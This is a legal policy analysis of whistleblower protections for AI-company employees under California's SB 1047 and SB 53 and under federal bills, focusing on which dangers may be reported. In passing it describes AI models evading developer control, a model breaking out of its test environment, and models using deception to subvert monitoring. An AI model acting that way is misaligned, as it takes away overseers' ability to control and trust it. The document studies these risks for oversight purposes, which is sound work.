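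Anthropic was the main exception. In its July letter, it supported whistleblower protections in principle but called this language "too broad". It feared "spurious 'whistleblowing'" that would leak intellectual property or disrupt companies for reasons with little connection to catastrophic risk. It wanted to protect only reports that a company had made false statements about its safety protocol or failed to follow it. That change would have removed protection for reporting dangers that broke no law. If a company had written a weak protocol, followed it and described it honestly, the bill would not have protected an employee who thought the model could kill thousands of people and reported it.

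In response to the fear of leaks, Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that the bill protected only disclosures to government officials, so an employee could not have used it to justify giving secrets to a competitor or a newspaper. The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could publish a complaint in the public interest, but had to remove confidential information first. A report of a lawful danger had to concern a disaster on the scale of the harms the bill listed. Trivial complaints were more likely to be reports of violations, because section 22603 also imposed paperwork duties, such as keeping copies of old protocols.

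Legislators did not make the change. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the "overly expansive whistleblower protections" remained, along with other problems. It still expected the burdens to be manageable if the state applied the bill sensibly, and thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill in September, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

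Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His veto message does not mention whistleblowers (Newsom, 2024). He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by cost and size, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. A California governor cannot veto a single clause of an ordinary bill, so the veto is poor evidence of what Newsom thought about protecting warnings of lawful dangers. He also warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The whistleblower clause was meant to cover those models too, at least in companies that also trained a large one.

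## What danger can be reported under SB 53?

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, just over three months after the veto of SB 1047, and Governor Newsom signed it that September. It demands much less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have. It mainly requires them to publish how they manage the gravest risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. But it does protect some warnings about dangers that break no law.

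The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bars AI developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who warn that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". This protection is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, and section 1107 defines its terms. SB 1047's explicit ban on retaliation covered only reports to two state officials, whereas section 1107.1 also protects employees who report such a danger to a manager. It separately protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53.

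### Seven conditions for a reportable danger

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of catastrophic risk in force since January 1, 2026. Combined with section 1107.1, in the text FindLaw gives, it sets seven conditions:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.
- The danger results from a risk that is foreseeable and material.
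- By developing, storing, using or deploying a "foundation model", the developer would contribute materially to the harm.
- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.
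- None of the exclusions applies.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that these conditions hold, but needs it for every one of them.

It is unclear what "specific and substantial danger" adds to the rest of the provision. A foreseeable risk of 51 deaths is surely substantial, so "specific" is more likely to exclude a warning. If California judges adopted the Federal Circuit's reading, an employee could show a catastrophic risk and still lose because the harm was too improbable or distant to be specific. But SB 53 directs judges to construe the act liberally.

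The danger must also be to "public health or safety", which fits poorly with the billion-dollar threshold. If an AI agent stole $2 billion from a bank without hurting anyone, the loss would be large enough to count as catastrophic, but the developer's lawyer could argue that the theft endangered only money. The employee could answer that the legislature probably would not have listed theft and extortion if it had meant to exclude warnings about them.

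SB 1047 would have covered only an "unreasonable" risk, a standard that could lead a judge to weigh the cost of prevention and what other companies do. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk and doesn't define those words. Whether a risk meets that standard doesn't obviously depend on how careful the developer was. Safeguards matter if they make the risk too small to be material, but a developer couldn't answer a warning by showing that its competitors take the same risk. The risk can come from storing a model as well as from releasing it, so an employee could report weak security if thieves might use the stolen model to make a biological weapon.

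Most of SB 53's other duties concern "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model can be any size, but it must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Wiener told an Assembly committee on September 11, 2025, that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). A model trained only on genetic sequences is probably too specialized to be a foundation model under SB 53, although an employee of a large laboratory could have reported its dangers under SB 1047.

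The casualty threshold is *more than* 50 people, so a risk of exactly 50 deaths is not enough. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, though section 1107 doesn't define a serious injury. A fall in share value doesn't count toward the billion dollars. The San Francisco Public Press misread this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. The rule concerns "damage to or loss of property", and the whistleblower chapter refers to such damage only when it defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

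### Which disasters are on the list

SB 53's definition can cover a model's help with a weapon even when a person is in charge, typically a terrorist who asks the model for advice. It covers cyberattacks and the four listed crimes only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that a cyberattack, murder or theft directed by a human falls outside the definition "no matter how large the scale".

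The wording could be read another way. A criminal who gives an AI agent a target in the morning and returns in the evening has directed the attack, but arguably hasn't meaningfully overseen or supervised it. As agents work alone for longer, more attacks will fall into this gray area. An attack is clearly excluded if the criminal writes the plan and uses the model at each step.

Careless killing is not on the list either. Suppose a model running a chemical plant makes reckless errors that cause an explosion and kill 200 people. A warning about this would qualify only if a court found the equivalent of murder or assault, or if the model had evaded someone's control. Evading control is the broadest item because it requires neither a crime nor a weapon, but the incident must still reach the casualty or damage threshold.

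Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical evaluator who reports that a newly released model can carry out cyberattacks once someone gets around its safeguards. This evaluator would have trouble meeting two of the conditions. The expected damage of tens of millions of dollars is too low to qualify, so the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that crippled infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The evaluator would also have to argue that the criminal who got around the safeguards would then leave the model largely unsupervised.

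To report the danger under SB 53, an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have needed evidence that a similar escape could do far more damage. A model that breaks out of its test environment is probably evading its developer's control, but an intrusion into one company's systems is unlikely to cost a billion dollars.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. One covers information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on this exclusion merely by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers. Another covers harm caused by a model together with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute.

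The most controversial exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, objects that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health (Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). The Public Press notes that the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the legislature added the exclusion. The exclusion would probably leave a warning about how the military plans to use a model unprotected. An employee who thought the model was also dangerous in civilian hands could still report that danger, because it wouldn't come from the government's activity.

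### How the definition changed during 2025

SB 53 began as a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The March 27 version, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), protected reports of a "critical risk", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), used the same term. By July 8, legislators had changed the term to "catastrophic risk" and added transparency duties, according to the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They amended the bill again on September 2 and 5, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025).

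| | March 27 | July 8 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion, not counting lost share value |
| Developer's role | Its activities "will result in" the harm | They "will materially contribute to" the harm | Same as July |
| Events that count together | No limit | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
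| Weapons | Creation and release of a weapon | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Same as July |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that a model conducts or assists | Only those with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by a model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Human role in those crimes | Limited intervention | Limited intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
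| Evading control | Included | Included | Included |
| Separate danger test | None | None | "Specific and substantial danger" |

Some of these changes helped whistleblowers. The casualty threshold had fallen to 50 by September 2, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Whistleblowers can also show more easily that a company will "materially contribute to" a disaster than that its activities "will result in" one, especially if a terrorist would do the killing.

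But other changes excluded whole kinds of disaster. Suppose a model working without supervision steals $1,000 from each of two million people over a year. The July text could have counted this as one "scheme" worth $2 billion, but the enacted text requires a single incident, and it is hard to call this one. The July text also covered a model that assists in a cyberattack, for example by advising a hacker who shuts down a power grid. The enacted text excludes that case because the hacker supervises the attack. Finally, an employee in July needed reasonable cause to believe only that the developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk, while the enacted text also requires the danger to be specific and substantial.

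At the September 11 hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, praised the protection for reporting a specific and substantial danger and said it had been in the bill, "I believe, since the beginning". The original bill included some protection for whistleblowers, but not the danger test she read out.

It isn't clear who asked for each amendment. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that hearing, attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Soon afterward, the Public Press asked Wiener to explain those amendments. He said he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

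### Reporting a broken rule instead

An employee who can't show a catastrophic danger may be able to show that the developer broke one of SB 53's transparency rules. Section 1107.1 protects that report too, even if the breach endangers no one. Employees whom section 1107.1 doesn't cover can make the same report under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, because the conduct is now illegal.

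The rules are strictest for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

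Frontier developers of any size may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who reports a company's failure to disclose an incident necessarily reveals the incident.

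These rules help Bullock and Arnold's evaluator considerably if the company is a large frontier developer. Suppose the company's framework promises strong safeguards for any model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, but it releases the model the evaluator tested with safeguards that its own staff find easy to defeat. The evaluator could report a breach of the framework without estimating the damage. Before SB 53, the company could avoid most of the legal risk by saying nothing about its tests. Now, if it tested for catastrophic risk under its framework, leaving the results out of its report on the model is a breach. A smaller frontier developer can still say nothing about its tests, because its report on a new model only has to contain basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

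The company's false public statements are of limited use to the evaluator because SB 53 forbids false statements about *catastrophic* risk, so the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds apply here too. A lie about a model that could do $50 million of damage might break consumer-protection law, but it would break this rule only if it also misrepresented a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework.

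SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If managers honestly and reasonably think the chance of a disaster is negligible, their reassuring statement may break no rule, even if the evaluator thinks the chance is 5 percent. An evaluator who knows the managers' reasons may then lack reasonable cause to believe the statement broke a rule.

A large developer that writes an undemanding framework, follows it and publishes honest test results breaks none of these rules, however dangerous its model is. Bullock and Arnold had seen this weakness in tying protection to company policy. SB 53 limits it somewhat by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and an employee can report a failure to do so. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, so an employee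 who thinks a risk the developer has openly accepted is too high has to rely on the protection for reporting a danger.

The kind of report also affects what the state can do with it. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. If the developer is acting lawfully, the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. The Attorney General can still pass the warning to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 doesn't give any of them the power to stop a release.

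### Does someone have to be hurt first?

The Public Press reported in December 2025 that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. A table in the article went further and listed employees as "not protected" before harm occurs. Wiener had told the newspaper that he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm.

Section 1107.1 protects reports made before anyone is hurt, because it covers a developer's activities that "pose" a danger resulting from a "risk". An evaluator who finds that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent can report the danger before the model is released. Many breaches of the transparency rules also happen before any harm, such as when a developer releases a model without running the safety tests promised in its framework.

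The confusion comes from the term "critical safety incident". Section 1107 lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, if this causes death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

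All but the last require actual harm. The whistleblower chapter refers to these incidents only to identify covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the *risk* of such incidents. These employees can report a danger before any incident happens. The Public Press mistook the incidents for a list of what employees may report. Luskin makes a similar mistake in objecting that harm shouldn't have to "result in these dramatic occurrences" before someone can blow the whistle. Luskin also leaves deception, the only kind of incident that doesn't require harm, off the list.

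The harm requirements do limit the duty to report incidents. A developer has no duty to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody, so an employee can't report the developer's silence about it as a breach of that duty. The committee's September analysis confirms that amendments limited some kinds of incident to those "that actually result in harm".

Actual harm doesn't guarantee protection either. Suppose a developer loses control of a model, ten people die, and the developer reports the incident on time. An employee who then tells the Attorney General that the model remains dangerous is protected only if there is a continuing risk of catastrophe or some other breach. Critics told the Public Press that Wiener's answer was true only for catastrophes. They were right about lawful dangers, because SB 53 doesn't protect reports of those below the catastrophic threshold, even after someone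 is hurt.

### Is the definition too narrow?

The Institute for Law & AI calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law can cover a serious danger to one person. It also worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how much harm a new technology might do. If an employee expects an unsafe model to kill 49 people and the company is breaking no rule, section 1107.1 doesn't protect the employee for reporting it.

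Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to be confident of proving the amount of damage. This overstates the legal standard, since section 1107.1 requires reasonable cause rather than proof. But Rosenberg is right about the practical difficulty, because it is much easier for an evaluator to show that a model gives dangerous instructions than to show how many people will die if someone follows them.

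The threshold probably matters least for biological weapons and most for accidents and cyberattacks. If a model gives expert help in creating a contagious pathogen, an AI company's employee can reasonably fear more than 50 casualties. The effects of an attack on a hospital network depend on how long the systems are down and how many patients need urgent care, which the employee has little way of knowing.

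The single-incident rule excludes harms that accumulate. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had encouraged children to kill themselves, and said this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". It almost certainly falls outside them, because each death would ordinarily be a separate incident and encouraging suicide isn't clearly among the listed events. Even if a company knew that its chatbot had contributed to a hundred suicides, an employee who reported it would have to identify a violation of the law to be protected.

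The committee defended the list of disasters by citing the expert group Newsom had commissioned after the veto. The group had recommended that legislators focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee argued that each listed ability would previously have required expert knowledge. This is a good reason to include help with weapons and to exclude information that anyone can look up.

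That is a poor reason to exclude cyberattacks that people direct. The committee itself wrote that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a frontier model can now write the malicious code. That increases the danger from unskilled criminals even if they supervise every step. Wiener's examples of what the bill was about included models that help people disable the electric grid or the banks. If a human directs the shutdown, the enacted definition probably doesn't cover it.

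Industry groups thought the definition was still too broad or too vague. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that "catastrophic risk" covered hypothetical scenarios and called one of them, the evasion of human control, highly abstract. It also objected to the phrase "materially likely", which isn't in the enacted definition. CalChamber and two technology associations called the danger test "inherently subjective" because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They asked for a bright line and wanted protection to depend on illegality, as in section 1102.5.

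They also argued that existing laws covered AI safety. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, but that act's whistleblower provision concerns fraud and securities violations. Their other example, a state law on unsafe working conditions, doesn't help an employee worried about people outside the company.

The complaint about subjectivity is stronger. Two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a risk is material, and a threshold number of deaths doesn't settle the disagreement when both are estimating an event that hasn't happened. The numerical thresholds make it easier for a company to reject minor complaints, but they don't give either side a clear rule in the cases that matter most.

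Sunny Gandhi, a vice president at Encode AI, made a more practical case for limits, telling the Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, more of them might abuse them, and that the sponsors took companies' fears about trade secrets seriously. This is mainly an argument for limiting who may report, and a weaker one for limiting which dangers they may report. Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not to newspapers or competitors. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. An employee who warned the Attorney General of a danger to 30 people would therefore expose no more trade secrets than one who warned of a danger to 60.

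A lower threshold would probably produce more reports, including some mistaken ones, and the state would need staff who could assess them. There are no public figures yet on how many reports the present definition produces. From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that it has reviewed, but this can't show how many others kept quiet because they expected fewer deaths than the definition requires. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but its mandate doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk. Changing the thresholds would take a new bill, and Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

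## What would the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act count as a danger?

Grassley's federal bill uses the phrase Congress wrote for government employees in 1978, "substantial and specific danger". It sets no minimum number of deaths, so an employee could report a lawful model they expected to kill 49 people, or five. It also sets no minimum for damage, doesn't limit disasters to listed causes, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But the employee must be reporting a failure "to appropriately respond" to the danger, a condition the 1978 law lacks.

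### What a worker could report

The U.S. Senate text, S. 1792, protects reports of "AI violations" and "AI security vulnerabilities". Section 2 defines an AI violation as either of the following:

- any violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI;
- any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that the development, deployment or use of AI "may pose" to public safety, public health or national security.

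An AI security vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or otherwise.

A report of a federal violation can qualify without involving danger. Read literally, "committed during" would even cover a company's breach of federal overtime rules while training a model, though a judge might require a closer connection to AI. Violations of state law don't count. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), object that a researcher who reported a breach of California's AI safety rules would have no federal protection. They want Congress to add state laws on AI to the definition. California already protects such reports, so the larger problem is that few federal rules govern AI development, which means a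 warning about a dangerous model will usually have to qualify under the clause on dangers.

### Dangers that SB 53 leaves out

That clause covers several dangers that SB 53 excludes. An employee could report that a model helps hackers shut down power grids, even if a human supervises every step of the attack. They could also warn that a model running a chemical plant makes reckless errors, or that a chatbot has contributed to a series of suicides. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, an evaluator finds that a model can carry out cyberattacks once someone gets around its safeguards. Under this clause, the evaluator wouldn't need to show that the damage could reach $1 billion.

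The federal bill is narrower than SB 53 for purely financial losses. SB 53 counts property damage toward its threshold, whereas the federal clause covers only public safety, public health and national security. If an AI agent could steal $2 billion from a bank, an employee would have to argue under the federal bill that the theft threatened more than money. The collapse of a large bank might endanger national security, but the same sum stolen in small amounts from millions of customers probably wouldn't.

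The bill adds national security to the 1978 phrase but doesn't define the term. The addition would help an employee who feared that a model could reveal weaknesses in American weapons to a foreign military, which might be hard to describe as a danger to public health or safety. The bill also has no exclusion like SB 53's for lawful federal government activity, so an employee could warn Congress that a military system built on the company's model misidentifies targets. But the bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it wouldn't protect an employee who illegally disclosed classified information to give that warning.

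The danger has to be substantial and specific, even though the words "may pose" seem to allow warnings about remote possibilities. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports of "highly speculative future harms" will probably not qualify. The Federal Circuit counts it against an employee if the harm is improbable or distant. Its decisions wouldn't bind the Department of Labor or the district courts that would hear claims under the bill, but when Congress reuses an established legal phrase, courts usually presume that it meant to keep the established meaning.

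The bill's definition of artificial intelligence is much broader than those in the California texts. It contains five overlapping descriptions, one of which is "a set of techniques, including machine learning," designed to approximate a cognitive task. The bill sets no computing threshold, and the danger can come from using AI as well as from developing it. For example, a nurse could report that a hospital keeps relying on diagnostic software that misses a deadly infection.

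The bill excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded," and gives word processors and map navigation systems as examples. A company would have a weak argument that this excludes a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because the AI is the product rather than a component of something else. An assistant built into a word processor is a harder case, although an employee could avoid the problem by making the report about the underlying model. The exclusion may have little effect, because it narrows the term "artificial system," which the bill's description of AI as a set of techniques doesn't use.

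### Security lapses that endanger nobody

The bill counts any failure or lapse that "could potentially allow" a person to acquire emerging AI technology as an AI security vulnerability, even if it doesn't endanger the public. An engineer who found a laboratory's model weights on a poorly protected server could report this without predicting what a thief would do with them. The engineer could report it even if the company had already begun to fix the problem, because coverage under this part of the bill doesn't depend on how the company responded. Under SB 53, the engineer would have to connect the weak security to a catastrophic risk or show that the company had broken one of that law's transparency rules.

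The system's performance, complexity or autonomy must match or exceed what experts generally consider state of the art at the time of the lapse. A model that led the field a year ago may no longer qualify, even if it can still help someone make a weapon. An employee worried about its theft would then have to rely on the clause on dangers. Deliberately publishing a model's weights probably falls outside this definition too, because it isn't a lapse in security.

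Bullock and Arnold read the provision as covering the theft of "algorithmic secrets" as well as model weights. The text doesn't clearly cover such secrets, because it defines emerging AI technology as a type of artificial system, meaning software, a tool or something similar, and a document describing a new training method may not be one. Congress should say so in the Act if it wants employees to report weak protection for such documents.

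### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the response requirement, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that it would place a "double evidentiary burden" on employees, who would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response. Because the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, they expect years of uncertainty while courts work out what it means. They also think a company accused of retaliation could point to any response, "however cosmetic or insufficient", and argue that the employee never had protection.

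Section 3 of the bill protects a report of any conduct that the person "reasonably believes constitutes" an AI violation. Employees therefore need to show only that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could have thought that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. They don't have to prove that either was true. This means a cosmetic response is a poor defense for an employer if the employee has good reason to think it is cosmetic.

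In Bullock and Arnold's example of the evaluator, the company responds to the danger with safeguards that its employees think are easy to circumvent. If the evaluator has test results showing how easily the safeguards fail, the company's response shouldn't defeat the claim. It may even strengthen the claim, since the company knew about the danger and released the model with weak protection.

Employees who know less would have more trouble. A junior evaluator may understand what a model can do but not know what executives are doing about it. If a manager says another team is handling the problem and refuses to give details, the evaluator has little basis for calling the response inappropriate. A company could weaken its employees' protection by keeping its safety decisions secret from them.

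The requirement also creates a timing problem. Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, tells a supervisor that afternoon, and is fired on Tuesday. When the evaluator spoke, nobody had yet failed to respond to the danger, because nobody else knew about it. The bill protects internal reports only if they concern an AI violation or security vulnerability, or something the employee reasonably believes is one, so the company could argue that this warning didn't qualify.

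A judge might avoid that result by treating the company's lack of earlier precautions as the failure. But the evaluator would be safer waiting until managers had learned of the danger from someone else and done nothing, and a law meant to expose dangers shouldn't encourage that delay.

There is a reasonable case for giving companies a chance to act. They test models partly to discover dangerous capabilities, and a company that finds one and postpones the release has done what the public would want. Without a limit like this, an employee might send confidential test results to a member of Congress while colleagues were already fixing the problem. The bill's drafters may also have wanted to name something that a company does or fails to do, because the bill protects reports of "conduct" and a danger by itself isn't conduct. Gitau and colleagues accept that the phrase may have been "a benign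 drafting choice".

But the words "substantial and specific" already protect a responsible company to a large extent. If it has locked a dangerous model away and is repairing it, harm is unlikely, and a court that followed the Federal Circuit would count that against the employee. New York's section 740 gives companies time more directly, by usually requiring workers to give a supervisor a chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body. It also avoids the drafting problem by covering any "activity, policy or practice" that poses a danger.

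The New York rule doesn't delay reports to a supervisor. The federal bill lets an employee go straight to the government, but it also applies its response requirement to internal reports. It could deny protection to the report that would give a company its chance to act.

The word "appropriately" could also revive the argument that a warning doesn't qualify for protection if reasonable people could defend the decision it criticizes. The Federal Circuit rejected that argument in the case of Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief. Under the federal bill, a company could argue that releasing a model with modest safeguards was a defensible judgment and therefore an appropriate response. The employee's best answer would be that it is reasonable to believe the safeguards are inadequate if competent experts disagree about them. That answer ought to succeed, but someone would probably have to litigate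 it first.

The clause is broader in one respect than its critics assume, because it doesn't specify who must have failed to respond. Gitau and colleagues discuss only the employer's response, but the clause would also cover a customer's. An engineer at an AI company who learned that a hospital was ignoring warnings about the company's diagnostic model could report the hospital's failure, even if the AI company had done everything it could. Congress could delete the response requirement without losing this coverage, because the shorter clause would protect reports of a danger regardless of who was responsible for it.

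The response requirement is a real defect, but probably not a fatal one. In an August article, three of the analysis's four authors called Grassley's bill the strongest federal proposal. Sayidali and colleagues also named three significant gaps in the AI whistleblower bills before Congress, concerning nondisclosure agreements, unpaid outside testers and company equity, but didn't include the response requirement.

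### Is the wording too vague?

In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold noted that industry hadn't pushed back substantially against the federal bill. But business groups called the similar danger test in SB 53 "inherently subjective". That complaint applies more strongly to the federal bill, since SB 53 at least adds numerical thresholds and a list of disasters. S. 1792 doesn't specify how many people must be at risk, how likely the harm must be or how quickly the company has to respond.

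Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody knows what the phrase means, because courts have applied it to traffic patrols and body armor, and a lawyer can compare a client's evidence with the evidence in those cases.

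The reply is less convincing for the rest of the definition, where Congress would be adding untested conditions to a tested standard. The existing cases don't establish how to weigh a small chance of an enormous disaster, as many AI warnings require. They also can't settle what counts as an appropriate response, because the 1978 provision doesn't include that test. The established phrase doesn't cover national security either.

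Vagueness in this bill does less harm to employers than it would in a law regulating how they build models. A company that isn't sure whether a report qualifies can comply by not punishing the employee. This could hurt the company if the employee disclosed valuable secrets on a weak pretext, but the bill protects only disclosures to government officials and suitable people inside the company. Employees who want to give a warning have no equally safe option, because they have to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. Vague wording is therefore more likely to silence employees than to burden companies unfairly.

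### The defense-bill amendment and the House draft

On June 24, 2026, Grassley and Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues call its protections "nearly identical" to those in Grassley's bill, S. 1792. They say the amendment strengthens the federal approach by covering contractors as well as employees, but S. 1792 already covers both. They don't say whether the amendment keeps the response requirement. If it does, the same dispute would apply to the amendment.

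A House draft differs more, because it omits S. 1792's clause on dangers from the definition of an AI violation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), on June 4. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the House companion to Grassley's bill among the measures the draft incorporates, and Section 113 does copy most of S. 1792, including its remedies and its ban on waivers.

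| | S. 1792 | House draft, section 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal law | Related to or committed during the development, deployment or use of AI | Related to the development, deployment or operation of AI |
| Danger that breaks no law | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Not in the definition, but possibly covered through Title 5 |
| National security | Named in the clause on dangers | Not named |
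| Security lapse | Covered if someone could acquire state-of-the-art AI | No separate protection |
| Common commercial products | Excluded | Not excluded |

The draft might still protect warnings about lawful dangers through a cross-reference. Besides reports of AI violations, section 113 covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of section 2302(b) of Title 5, the law for government employees. The "substantial and specific danger" test comes from one of those paragraphs, paragraph (8).

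If the cross-reference applies that test to private companies, the draft is in one way broader than Grassley's bill, because Title 5 has no response requirement. The cross-reference would also bring in the protections in paragraph (9), including one for refusing an order to break the law, which Gitau and colleagues complain is missing from S. 1792.

A company would argue that only government employees can make a disclosure "under" Title 5, so the cross-reference adds nothing for its own staff. That reading would leave the words with almost no effect, because the draft regulates employers engaged in commerce, and government employees already have Title 5 protection. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute meaningless, which favors the employee.

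But the sponsors haven't described the section that way. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says it protects people who report "a violation of federal AI law" and doesn't mention Title 5. DLA Piper also describes it as covering violations. A worker deciding whether to report a lawful danger shouldn't have to depend on an unexplained cross-reference, especially when the drafters could have copied the clause from S. 1792.

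Other parts of the House draft would make some dangerous conduct illegal, and employees could then report it as a violation. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as SB 53 requires. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas SB 53 requires developers to report a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. An employee who revealed that a developer had concealed a theft that hurt nobody would be reporting a breach of federal law. These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date, but employees would have fewer violations to report under it once the duties expired.

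The draft could also remove protection that workers already have. For three years, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It spares state laws of general applicability, so New York's section 740 should survive. DLA Piper thinks the block could displace SB 53, but it isn't clear that it would reach that law's whistleblower provisions, which regulate employment rather than development. If courts applied the block to those provisions and rejected the broad reading of the Title 5 cross-reference, California employees would lose their protection for reporting a lawful catastrophic risk and get no federal replacement.

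### Where the federal texts stand

As of the latest report on each, none of the three texts had passed either chamber. Grassley's bill has gained a seventh sponsor, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, according to the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists a letter supporting the bill, signed by the National Whistleblower Center and 21 other groups. The last action BillTrack50 records for the bill is its referral to committee in May 2025.

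The defense-bill amendment offers a faster route, but it may not get a vote. The Senate ordered amendment 6115 to lie on the table, which left it available for senators to take up later. Senators submitted more than 200 amendments that day. The protections would become law this way only if the final defense bill includes them, both chambers pass it, and the president signs it. Like Grassley's bill, the amendment lapses if it isn't enacted before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

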